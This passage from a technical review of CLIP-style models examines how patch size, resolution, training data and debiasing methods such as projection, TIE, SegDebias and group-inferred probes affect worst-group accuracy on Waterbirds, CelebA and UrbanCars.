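| WebLI (SigLIP 2) | 80.4 | 79.2 | −1.2 |

The average change is −6.8 points, but all the large losses are in models trained on 400 million image-text pairs. With more data, patch size made almost no difference, except in the odd DataComp result. The two DataComp models probably differ in more than patch size. They are the only pair in which the model with larger patches also did better on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP lists a second ViT-B/16 from the DataComp project that was trained on less data. On CelebA, where the face fills the picture, larger patches raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

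Resolution has a weaker and less regular effect. Across 25 comparisons, higher resolution raised scores by 1.7 points on ImageNet and 3.4 on UrbanCars, and lowered them by 0.3 on CelebA. Individual results vary widely. For MetaCLIP 2, going from 224 to 378 pixels raised the H model's score from 46.1% to 76.8% but lowered the bigG model's from 52.0% to 31.2%. Higher resolution should matter more for small objects, as the COVAR results suggest, but UrbanCars doesn't test this because its cars are all about the same size.

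### More data and better data

The correlation with dataset size comes largely from the lower end of the range. Models trained on the CommonPool web collection average 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group with 13 million pairs, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with a billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. There was no gain from a billion to 12.8 billion pairs, even though the models in OpenCLIP's list trained on 12.8 billion are also larger. LAION-2B models also average only slightly higher than LAION-400M models, at 62.2% compared with 60.3%.

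Sarridis and colleagues attribute a 25-point difference in accuracy on UrbanCars entirely to curation, the selection of good image-caption pairs. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B average 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. There are three problems with this explanation.

First, DFNDR-2B is more than a filtered dataset. The models trained on it appear to come from a single project, which Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileCLIP2*, describe. They added machine-written captions to filtered web images and stored the embeddings that two larger CLIP models gave to each image and text. Their small models then learned partly by distillation, which means imitating the larger models' similarity tables:

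$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

The second term is small when the small model's probabilities over the captions and images in a batch closely match those of the larger models. In a trial on about 12 million images, switching from DataComp to the better-filtered DFN images raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.6% to 49.9%. Adding distillation and machine-written captions then raised it to 63.0%. The change in training method thus raised accuracy more than twice as much as the better filter did, but nobody has measured their separate effects on UrbanCars.

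Second, CommonCrawl-2.5B seems to be filtered. OpenCLIP labels the weights trained on it as MetaCLIP models, and MetaCLIP curates web data by balancing what the captions mention.

The third problem is the mix of model sizes. CommonCrawl-2.5B's low average comes from its L, H and bigG models. Its ViT-B/16 scores 70.8%, better than the LAION-2B ViT-B/16.

Other comparisons give less reason to credit the filter alone. Models trained on DFN-2B, which has the filtering but not the distillation, average 62.8%, about the same as LAION-2B models. The original MobileCLIP family, which used distillation with DataComp images and older teacher models, averages 60.6%. In these comparisons, neither ingredient alone produces a score near 78.7%, so the combination or the better teachers may explain it. DFN-5B models do average 77.0%, but there are few of them. Training data still matters. Among the ViT-B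 models above, even without the SigLIP 2 pair, the score varies with the training data by 20 points for 16-pixel patches and by 41 for 32-pixel ones.

### Why CounterAnimal seems to disagree

On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that larger models lose less accuracy in unusual places and that more data hardly helps. Both studies tested the CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, so their results can stand side by side:

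| LAION-2B model | CounterAnimal, hard photographs (%) | CounterAnimal drop (points) | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 72.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 48.8 |
| ViT-g/14 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 70.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 78.4 |

The results on size differ partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Naming an animal from 1,000 classes, as in CounterAnimal, is hard, and larger models are better at it on all backgrounds, which shrinks the drop in accuracy. Telling a pickup from a sedan, as in UrbanCars, is easy, so better recognition adds little and the result depends more on the prompts and the second object. CounterAnimal also varies only the background. On UrbanCars images with a conflicting background, larger models tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49, but the conflicting object weakens the trend.

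The two studies barely conflict on training data. Wang and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, and moving from the first to the second also adds only two points to the UrbanCars average. Sarridis and colleagues report a correlation across datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and most of the improvement comes before the step from LAION-400M to LAION-2B.

### Checkpoints that did well on both tests

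Six checkpoints are among the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars:

| Checkpoint | ImageNet (%) | CelebA worst group (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400M/14, 384 pixels | 83.1 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
| SigLIP SO400M/14, 378 pixels | 83.1 | 88.3 | 81.6 |
| SigLIP SO400M/16, multilingual, 256 pixels | 81.5 | 87.8 | 80.0 |
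| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 80.1 | 87.6 | 78.4 |

Six checkpoints make both lists. About two would do so by chance if the rankings were unrelated, so this is some evidence of a shared strength. Sarridis and colleagues call the six "safe choices", but two tests are too few to support that. The first and fourth rows are probably the same weights with slightly different input sizes, yet they differ by 4.8 points on UrbanCars, or six images out of 125. The top scores are also likely to be partly luck, because they were selected as the best from a long list.

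### A procedure for choosing

The table above is a reasonable place to start, but the decision should rest on images from the intended use.

1. **Draw up a shortlist of five to ten checkpoints.** Include several training datasets and more than one size. The functions documented in OpenCLIP's *list pretrained* page find all checkpoints with a given dataset tag. Some weights appear both with and without "quickgelu" in the name. This is a detail of the network's arithmetic, and the version loaded should match the one used in training.
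2. **Collect test images for every combination of class and suspected feature.** For a wildlife camera that might mean each species by day and by night, near and far. At an accuracy of 80%, a standard error of two points takes 400 images per group.
3. **Write several sets of prompts** that between them cover all the subtypes in each class, and run every checkpoint with all of them. A checkpoint that does well with only one wording is a risky choice. Accuracy by class as well as by group will show whether a low score comes from a preference for one answer.
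4. **Compare checkpoints on the same images.** Suppose that, of $n$ images in a group, checkpoint A alone is right on $b$ and checkpoint B alone on $c$. A's lead is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 125 images, $b=15$ and $c=9$, the lead is 4.8 points and its standard error 3.9, too little to prefer A.

5. **Choose on one half of the images and report the accuracy on the other half**, with the margin of error for every group. The score that won the comparison will usually be too high.

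Anyone who plans to train a probe should compare shortlisted checkpoints by fitting the probe on each one. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, larger models gave better group-balanced probes even where their zero-shot accuracy gap did not narrow, so a checkpoint that ranks low with zero-shot prompts may be the best one to train on.

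## Correcting zero-shot predictions without labelled images

Several methods can raise a checkpoint's worst-group accuracy without any images labelled by class, by changing the prompts, the embeddings or the image. On Waterbirds, the better ones typically add 20 to 30 points to the worst-group accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but it stays far below the roughly 90% that group-balanced probes reach. Most of the methods require the user to name the spurious feature. Some also need unlabelled images, and two need neither.

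### Naming the background in the prompts

The simplest correction is to use group prompts, one for every combination of class and background. In Zhang and Ré's tests on Waterbirds they hardly helped ViT-L/14, but they raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 from 36.6% to 55.9%. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, saw the same contrast and compared two other ways of using such prompts. One averages the embeddings of each class's prompts over the backgrounds. The other first guesses the background from the image, then compares only the prompts that mention it. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

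| Prompts | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| Group prompts | 43.5 | 10.4 | 49.8 |
| Averaged over backgrounds | 60.3 | 64.2 | 39.1 |
| Background guessed first | 59.8 | 54.1 | 48.2 |

The gains from the last two methods are surprising, because if the background words moved both class embeddings equally, their effect would cancel in the comparison, as would that of an instruction to ignore the background. The improvement must come from how the encoder combines the words. Perhaps "a waterbird with a land background" shifts the meaning of "waterbird" away from water and towards the bird. Another encoder may not combine words in the same way, and the ResNet-50 gained little from averaging.

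### Projecting out a direction

Chuang and colleagues proposed a more direct edit in 2023. They find the direction that represents the background in the text embeddings and remove it from the embeddings of the class prompts. RoboShot, which Adila and colleagues published in 2024, removes spurious directions from the image embedding instead. It also asks a language model to list the spurious features, so the user doesn't have to think of them, and strengthens the directions of features that the language model lists as helpful.

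The basic operation in both methods is a projection. If $v$ is a vector of length one along the spurious direction, an embedding $h$ becomes

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Lu and colleagues criticise methods that edit only the text, because the edit may misalign text and images. With plain projection, however, editing the text has almost the same effect as editing the images, because the dot product of a projected image with a prompt equals the dot product of the original image with the projected prompt. The two versions can differ only if the software rescales the projected prompts.

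What does matter is the choice of $v$. Imagine an embedding with two coordinates, the first for the bird (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and the second for the background (1 for water, −1 for land). Let the difference between the two class prompts be $d=(0.6,\,0.8)$, so that the classifier gives more weight to the background than to the bird. A waterbird in a forest is the point (1, −1). Its score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the classifier wrongly answers "landbird". Projection changes the weights as follows:

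| Direction removed | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Score of a waterbird in a forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row $v$ points exactly along the background, and the projection works as intended. In the third row $v$ also points slightly towards the bird, as it might if the embedding of "water background" partly encoded "waterbird". The answer is still right, but the projection has removed nearly half the weight on the bird. A real embedding contains hundreds of other features that disturb the score, so a weaker bird signal means more errors. In the last row $v$ coincides with $d$, and the projection removes everything the classifier was using. This is the case in the theory of Setlur and colleagues, where "waterbird" and "water" have the same embedding.

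In published tests, these corrections have both raised and lowered accuracy. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, *SegDebias* reports that projecting the prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 61.4%. Adding a calibration step, which pulls together the embeddings of prompts that differ only in the background, raised it to 68.8%. On CelebA, projection alone lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 72.8% to 71.1%. In Lu and colleagues' tests of the same architecture on Waterbirds, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 45.2%, but average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 64.4%. Such a large drop would be expected if the projection had also removed information about the bird.

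### Shifting embeddings by a fixed amount

Lu and colleagues avoid much of this damage by subtracting the same vector from every image that has the same background. Their method, TIE, computes

$$h'=h-\lambda_a v_a$$

where $v_a$ is the text embedding of background $a$, rescaled to length one, and $\lambda_a$ is the average of $h\cdot v_a$ over the images with that background. Projection subtracts each image's own dot product, which may depend on the bird. TIE subtracts an average, so differences between birds on the same background survive.

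With two classes, this amounts to a separate decision threshold for each background. The shift changes the score by $-\lambda_a\,(v_a\cdot d)$, which is the same for all forest images, so it can't change how the model ranks them from most to least like a waterbird. If CLIP's scores don't separate the two kinds of bird in forests, TIE won't help. Lu and colleagues say their theorem identifies the best direction for the shift, but the accuracy in their proof depends only on the dot product of the shift with the classifier's weights, so any direction that gives the same threshold works equally well.

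The example above shows how well the shift tolerates an unequal mix of classes. In its worst case, the background direction coincides with $d$. If half of the forest images show waterbirds, their average dot product with $d$ is −0.8. After the shift, waterbirds in forests score 0.6 and landbirds score −0.6, so both are classified correctly. However, if nearly all the forest images show landbirds, the average is close to −1.4, and the shift leaves landbirds almost exactly at the threshold. The ideal average would count both classes equally, which requires class labels. Lu and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem in practice, because a statistical test found no significant difference between the average dot products of the two classes on Waterbirds. Such a test can miss a real difference, so the shift still calls for caution when one class greatly outnumbers the other.

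#### Guessing the background

TIE requires a background label for every image it classifies, including test images. A variant called TIE* uses CLIP to predict the background from prompts such as "a photo with a water background", so the user supplies only the background names and a set of unlabelled images. A wrong prediction shifts the image's embedding in the wrong direction, and worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14 was 61.6% with predicted labels, compared with 78.8% with true labels.

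Lu and colleagues got better guesses of the background by training a small separate network on labelled training images. With 1,000 of these images, TIE on a ViT-B/32 did nearly as well as with the true background labels. The labelling is worthwhile for some users, since marking a background as water or land takes no knowledge of birds.

The wording of the background prompts also affects accuracy. With the template "A photo with" and ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 54.0% for general words ("fluid" and "ground"), 61.6% for "water" and "land", and an average of 65.3% for specific terms such as "lake", "creek" and "farmland". Lu and colleagues therefore recommend specific words. But finding the best wording for a new task requires some labelled images to compare results on, as does choosing every other setting in these methods.

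In one set of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions and never beside malignant ones. On these images, TIE* raised the worst-group accuracy of a biomedical CLIP model from 42.2% to 61.1%, whereas the calibrated projection of the prompts lowered it to 21.4%. TIE* does less well with convolutional encoders. On Waterbirds, it slightly lowered the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy, from 35.4% to 34.1%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text direction for the background matches the image direction poorly in that model.

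### Finding the background inside the image encoder

A direction taken from text may not match how the image encoder represents a background. Two methods therefore look for the background in image embeddings and use text only to recognise it.

#### Switching off attention heads

The image embedding from a vision transformer is a sum of vectors, one from each attention head and each of the other layers. Balasubramanian and colleagues score these components by how much each contributes to a named feature. For "location", they embed words such as "beach", "forest" and "marsh", and project the image embedding and its components onto the space these words span. A component scores highly if its projection correlates with that of the whole embedding across many images. They then pick ten components that score high for location and low for birds, and replace each one's output with its average over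 the Waterbirds images. Each of these components then contributes the same vector to every embedding, whatever the image's background.

The effect on their open CLIP ViT-B/16 was large in all four groups:

| Group | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50.7 | 74.6 |
| Landbirds on water | 53.4 | 74.4 |
| Landbirds on land | 94.8 | 85.7 |

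Accuracy now falls by 7 points for waterbirds and 11 for landbirds when the background conflicts, compared with 41 for both before the correction. However, the correction lowers accuracy by about ten points for birds in their usual places. The unweighted mean of the four groups rises from 72.7% to 79.0%, but with the groups weighted as in the training set, average accuracy falls from 92.1% to 84.2%. A user whose photographs mostly show birds in their usual places would therefore get more errors overall.

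The method considers only what each component adds directly to the embedding. It does not remove information about the background that a head can pass to later layers, which may be one reason why some dependence on the background remains.

#### Removing learned concepts

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, work on the finished embeddings instead. Their method has four steps:

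1. Collect the embeddings of all the images and find the 50 directions that account for most of their variation.
2. Rotate these directions so that each image depends strongly on a few of them and hardly at all on the rest. The rotated directions, which Zhao and colleagues call concepts, tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as butterflies feeding on flowers.
3. Compare each concept with descriptions such as "a [bird] with a [background] background". If the best matches mention the same background but different birds, treat the concept as spurious.
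4. Write each embedding as a sum of concepts, $h\approx\sum_j \alpha_j C_j$, and set $\alpha_j$ to zero for the spurious ones.

The concepts are orthogonal, so the last step is again a projection, but along directions that come from the images.

With a CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Zhao and colleagues report the worst-group gain as 22.6%, meaning percentage points. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the backgrounds, not from the compression.

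Their other results are weaker. On CelebA, with eyeglasses instead of gender as the spurious feature, removing the eyeglasses concepts raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.2 points. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs with 182 classes, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%. But average recall, the share of each class's images that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the classes, was only 0.6%. A model that always predicted the same class would score 1/182, or 0.5%. The higher accuracy probably means that the model predicted a common class more often.

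Zhao and colleagues prove that the rotation finds the true concepts if these vary independently and occasionally take extreme values. Spurious correlations violate the first condition by definition. The paper lists 4,795 Waterbirds images, which is the size of the training set, where bird and background nearly always match. The method's success on Waterbirds suggests that it tolerates some correlation, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

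### Training on CLIP's own guesses

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, train two new functions that transform the image and text embeddings. Unlike a projection, these functions can be nonlinear. The training maximises

$$\text{Dep}(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,S)+\text{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T\,\text{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

Here $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ are the transformed image and text embeddings, $Y$ is the class and $S$ is the spurious feature. Dep measures statistical dependence and is zero when two quantities are independent. The objective rewards information about the class, penalises information about the spurious feature, and keeps images and text aligned. When one function is fixed, the best version of the other can be computed directly, so training alternates between the two and needs no gradient descent.

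When FairerCLIP is trained with true labels for both the class $Y$ and the spurious feature $S$, it needs the same supervision as the group-balanced probes. Without labels, it uses CLIP's zero-shot predictions of both, so like TIE* it needs only unlabelled training images and the names of the classes and spurious features. It predicts the classes again after each round of training, using the improved embeddings, but keeps its first predictions of the spurious feature because later embeddings contain less information about it.

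Dehdashtian and colleagues also describe an intermediate setting that assumes labels for the spurious feature on the validation images but not on the training images, so its results still depend on some supervision. *SegDebias* quotes a worst-group accuracy of 78.1% for FairerCLIP on Waterbirds and lists it among methods that require training, but doesn't state which labels FairerCLIP used. That figure shouldn't count as a result without labels.

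Learning from CLIP's guesses is risky because its errors can be related to the background. On Waterbirds, CLIP's wrong guesses are mostly for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the guessed classes correlate more strongly with the background than the true classes do. The first term of the formula then rewards some of the background information that the second term penalises, and the result depends on how $\tau_I$ balances the two terms.

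### When nobody knows the spurious feature

The methods so far can correct only for features that are already suspected. The user has to name these features or, with RoboShot, a language model can suggest them. The remaining two methods don't need a suspected feature.

#### Choosing the prompt that separates the classes

*SAGE* describes a method that starts from 80 general prompt templates and picks one for each image. It chooses the template with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class similarity:

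$$\sigma_j=\max_i\,\cos(h,t_{ij})-\min_i\,\cos(h,t_{ij})$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the embedding of class $i$ in template $j$. The method then classifies the image with that template alone.

The theoretical argument for choosing the prompt with the largest difference between class scores is weak, because a strong shortcut can also produce a large difference. Suppose one template gives a waterbird in a forest similarities of 0.24 to "waterbird" and 0.23 to "landbird", and another gives 0.20 and 0.25. SAGE would choose the second template, which has the larger difference but gives the wrong answer. The argument relies on the claim that a prompt affected by a spurious feature gives the classes similar scores. But the proof in the paper assumes that the correct class has a probability near zero when the spurious feature dominates, which would make the difference large.

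The experiments show a modest benefit all the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five models:

| Prompt | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 36.7 | 75.3 |
| All 80 templates combined | 36.2 | 73.2 |
| One random template | 40.1 | 74.9 |
| Template chosen by SAGE | 44.9 | 80.6 |

The random template is the fairest comparison, and SAGE beats it by about five points on both datasets. The gain isn't consistent across models. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored lower on Waterbirds with SAGE (41.3%) than with random templates (45.8%). On CelebA, templates with larger differences tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models. The paper doesn't show this analysis for Waterbirds, where the shortcut is stronger and the argument is more likely to fail.

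#### Neutralising everything outside the object

*SegDebias* asks the user to name the object to be classified instead of the feature to ignore. For Waterbirds this is just "bird". One model finds a box around the bird and another traces its outline. The method then alters the pixels outside the outline until the background on its own is equally similar to every class prompt. If $b$ is the picture without the bird, it looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

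$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(f(b+\delta),t_i\big)-\cos\big(f(b+\delta),t_j\big)\Big]^2$$

Finally, it puts the bird back and classifies the whole image. The adjustment takes less than 70 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, not counting the time the other two models take.

With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA, where the named object was hair. Simpler treatments of the Waterbirds background did worse, with 56.5% when the bird was shown alone and 64.3% when it was pasted onto random noise. An empty background can evidently bias predictions towards one class too, and balancing the similarities corrects for that.

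Smaller models benefited less. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 10.6 points with a ViT-B/16 and 8.7 with a ViT-B/32, while average accuracy fell by 5 and 8 points respectively. The method also can't remove shortcuts inside the outline, such as hair length and style in CelebA, which still suggest the person's gender. It doesn't address camera traces that affect the object's own pixels either.

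### Which results can be compared

The table collects results for Waterbirds. "Names" means the names of the possible backgrounds.

| Method | Encoder | What the user supplies | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group prompts | ViT-L/14 | Names | 31.9 | 10.4 | Lu and colleagues |
| Prompts averaged over backgrounds | ViT-L/14 | Names | 31.9 | 64.2 | Lu and colleagues |
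| Calibrated projection | ViT-L/14 | Names | 31.9 | 58.6 | Lu and colleagues |
| RoboShot | ViT-L/14 | Names, or a language model's list | 31.9 | 45.2 | Lu and colleagues |
| TIE* | ViT-L/14 | Names, unlabelled images | 31.9 | 61.6 | Lu and colleagues |
| TIE | ViT-L/14 | Names, true background of every image | 31.9 | 78.8 | Lu and colleagues |
| RoboShot | ViT-L/14 | Names, or a language model's list | 27.6 | 48.1 | *SAGE* |
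| TIE* | ViT-L/14 | Names, unlabelled images | 27.6 | 39.1 | *SAGE* |
| SAGE | ViT-L/14 | Nothing | 27.6 | 47.8 | *SAGE* |
| Calibrated projection | ViT-L/14 | Names | 45.3 | 68.8 | *SegDebias* |
| SegDebias | ViT-L/14 | Name of the object | 45.3 | 71.6 | *SegDebias* |
| Concept removal | ViT-B/32 | Names, unlabelled images | 38.1 | 60.7 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Component ablation | ViT-B/16 | Names, unlabelled images | 50.7 | 74.4 | Balasubramanian and colleagues |

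Only rows from the same study are directly comparable, because zero-shot baselines vary so much between laboratories. The last two rows can't be ranked against any others, since they use different encoders, and Balasubramanian and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset.

A method's gain may not carry over from one study to another. TIE* added 30 points in its designers' own tests but 11 in those of *SAGE*. *SAGE* also tested TIE* on AltCLIP, a CLIP variant with a different text encoder, where it lowered worst-group accuracy from 37.2% to 21.0% on Waterbirds and from 80.2% to 48.6% on CelebA. Calibrated projection looks steadier on ViT-L/14, with gains of 27 and 24 points in two studies, but it worsened predictions on skin photographs.

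Of the methods Lu and colleagues tested on ViT-L/14 without background labels, averaging the prompts did best on Waterbirds and is the easiest to set up. It is a sensible first attempt for a user who can name the backgrounds. A user who can name only the object could try SegDebias if the object has a clear outline.

### Does removing one feature damage others?

A benchmark with one spurious feature can't show what else a correction has removed, so *SwordBench* tests projection with many features at once. For each feature, it finds a direction in an image encoder's embeddings, projects that direction out, and gives the result to a small trained classifier. It then measures collateral damage, the change in accuracy on images that didn't have the feature, which is ideally zero.

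On CelebA the classifier predicts gender, and the benchmark removes each of the other 39 attributes in turn. The result depends heavily on how one finds the direction. One method takes the average embedding of images with the attribute minus the average of those without it. Another fits a linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), and uses its weights. For DINOv2 embeddings the two compare as follows:

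| Measure | Difference of averages | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks an image with the attribute above one without it (%) | 83 | 88 |
| Highest similarity to another attribute's direction | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Collateral damage (points) | 15.3 | 0.02 |

Both directions detect the attributes about equally well, but removing the first changes the accuracy on gender by 15 points, while removing the second hardly changes it. This is probably because a difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of images. Most people wearing lipstick in CelebA are women, so the difference of averages for lipstick also points towards gender. The third row of the worked example shows the same problem, with a direction that partly points towards something the classifier needs.

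A direction can be harmless simply because it removes too little, so the SVM isn't always the better choice. Another test adds a watermark to photographs and measures how much of the accuracy loss remains after projection. For SigLIP embeddings and two kinds of watermark, 39% and 69% of the loss remained with the SVM direction, compared with 11% and 19% for the difference of averages. The averages came from the same photographs with and without watermarks, so little else could differ between them. No method recovered more than a fifth of the accuracy lost to noise or blur, and a single direction can't describe what blur does to an embedding.

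*SwordBench* fits its directions to labelled images, so it doesn't directly test directions derived from text. Text-derived directions probably resemble the difference of averages more than the SVM direction, since a text embedding reflects everything that usually accompanies the phrase in captions, with nothing to keep other features out. A user without class labels can run a simple version of the test by applying the correction to photographs that lack the spurious feature, such as birds against a plain sky, and looking at every image whose predicted class changes.

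## Retraining a classifier when group labels are missing

A user who has labelled training images by class but not by background can still get most of the benefit of a group-balanced probe. Researchers usually guess each image's group, then train a small classifier on the frozen embeddings, giving more weight to images in the rare guessed groups. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the best of these methods come within three points of the worst-group accuracy that the same training reaches with true group labels. However, many of the published results still depend on true group labels, because researchers used them to choose settings.

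### Asking CLIP for the background

Setlur and colleagues obtain the guesses from CLIP, since it names the background more reliably than the bird. Their method, Prompting for Robustness (PfR), works as follows on Waterbirds:

1. Compare each training image with one prompt for each background. The more similar prompt gives the guessed background.
2. Combine the guess with the image's known class. This makes four guessed groups $\hat G$.
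3. Train a linear classifier $f$ on the image embeddings with group DRO, using the guessed groups in place of true ones:

$$\min_f\ \max_{\hat G}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x\in\hat G\big]$$

People have already labelled the kind of bird in each training image, so CLIP isn't needed to identify it. The finished classifier doesn't need a guess about the background of new images.

Setlur and colleagues compare PfR with JTT (Just Train Twice), a method from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) that looks for rare groups among the errors of an ordinary classifier. All the methods below train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings:

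| Method | Waterbirds worst group (%) | Waterbirds average (%) | CelebA worst group (%) | CelebA average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.7 | 98.8 | 54.8 | 95.0 |
| JTT | 85.9 | 95.5 | 82.5 | 92.7 |
| PfR | 91.1 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| Group DRO with true groups | 93.2 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 92.3 |

PfR lowers average accuracy by three to four points, about as much as group DRO with true labels does.

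Setlur and colleagues also prove an upper bound on PfR's worst-group error. The bound is the error that group DRO would have with true groups, plus CLIP's average error in naming the background. The second term is too optimistic for small groups, because the proof replaces the error rate within a group with the error rate over all images, and the two can differ widely when a group is rare. CLIP's average error on the background is 3.7%, which would be 176 wrong guesses among the 4,795 training images. Those could include all 56 images of waterbirds on land. A safe bound would need CLIP's error rate in the worst group.

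#### The chest-drain test

PfR's most realistic test is detecting a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI chat model that accepts images, to look for drains in 2,400 X-rays from a public collection. Their prompt explained where a drain usually enters the chest and asked the model to describe any tubes before answering yes or no. They then trained linear classifiers on embeddings from MedCLIP, a medical variant of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy was 51.8% with ordinary training, 56.5% with JTT and 68.6% with PfR, while average accuracy was about 77% for all three.

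Because the worst-performing group here was not the smallest, methods that only give more weight to rare groups may help less than group DRO.

The dataset has no human labels for drains, so GPT-4V's answers also define the groups in the evaluation. If GPT-4V overlooks certain drains, those X-rays count as drain-free in both training and scoring, which may make PfR look better than it is. Without human labels, nobody knows how well retraining with true labels would have worked.

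### How wrong guesses change the training weights

Even a small error rate can have a large effect on a rare group. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. Suppose CLIP guesses 5% of the backgrounds wrongly in both groups. It then places 53 of the 56 in the "waterbird on land" group, along with 53 waterbirds that are really on water. If each of the four guessed groups receives a quarter of the total training weight, the weights are as follows:

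| Backgrounds guessed wrongly | Images guessed to be waterbirds on land | Of these, really on land | Total weight of the 56 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 56 | 25.0% |
| 5% | 106 | 53 | 12.6% |
| 10% | 156 | 50 | 8.2% |
| Ordinary training, no groups | – | – | 1.2% |

A 5% error rate in CLIP's guesses halves the weight of the group that most needs it. The three images that CLIP misses each get only an eighteenth of the weight they would have with correct guesses, hardly more than in ordinary training.

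Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, but wrong guesses about group labels affect it too. The 53 waterbirds on water are easy to classify, so they lower the guessed group's average loss, and group DRO shifts weight to other groups too early.

PfR loses only about two points to such errors on Waterbirds, probably because the extra images really are waterbirds, so they dilute the group without adding false labels. A user could remove most of the dilution by checking the 106 images in the small guessed group by hand, instead of labelling all 4,795.

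### Guessing groups from a classifier's errors

If nobody can name the spurious feature, a classifier's errors may still reveal which images conflict with it. JTT trains an ordinary classifier for a limited time and collects the training images it gets wrong, the error set $E$. It then trains a second classifier in which those images count λ times:

$$L=\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y)$$

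The first classifier must not train too long, because it would eventually fit every image and leave the error set empty.

Liu and colleagues tested JTT by retraining whole networks, not probes on CLIP. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented, because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while swapping every image in the set for a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends on how much weight each group gets, and hardly at all on which of its images are upweighted.

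CLIP offers a shortcut to an error set, since its zero-shot classifier makes mistakes without any training. Zhang and Ré treated the images that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong as one group in each class and those it gets right as another. They then balanced the groups, either by discarding images from the larger ones (subsampling) or by repeating images from the smaller ones (upsampling), and fitted a linear probe. The table compares their results with those for other probes in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, as worst-group accuracy in per cent:

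| How the groups were found | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (ordinary probe) | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Zero-shot errors, subsampled | 63.9 | 76.9 | 51.9 | 76.3 |
| Zero-shot errors, upsampled | 51.3 | 89.6 | 65.9 | 83.7 |
| JTT | 61.7 | 60.2 | 83.6 | 75.6 |
| True groups (DFR) | 73.2 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 85.6 |

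Using zero-shot errors to find the rare images works well on CelebA but poorly on Waterbirds. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, it does no better than an ordinary probe, or even worse. One reason is that zero-shot CLIP classifies many of the rare images correctly. With the ResNet-50, it misclassified only 26 of the 56 waterbirds on land, compared with 44 for JTT. The other 30 stayed in the large group of correctly classified images and kept a low weight. A good error set needs a classifier that relies on the background more than zero-shot CLIP does.

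### Project-Probe-Aggregate

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* therefore makes the first classifier worse on purpose. The method, PPA for short, has three steps.

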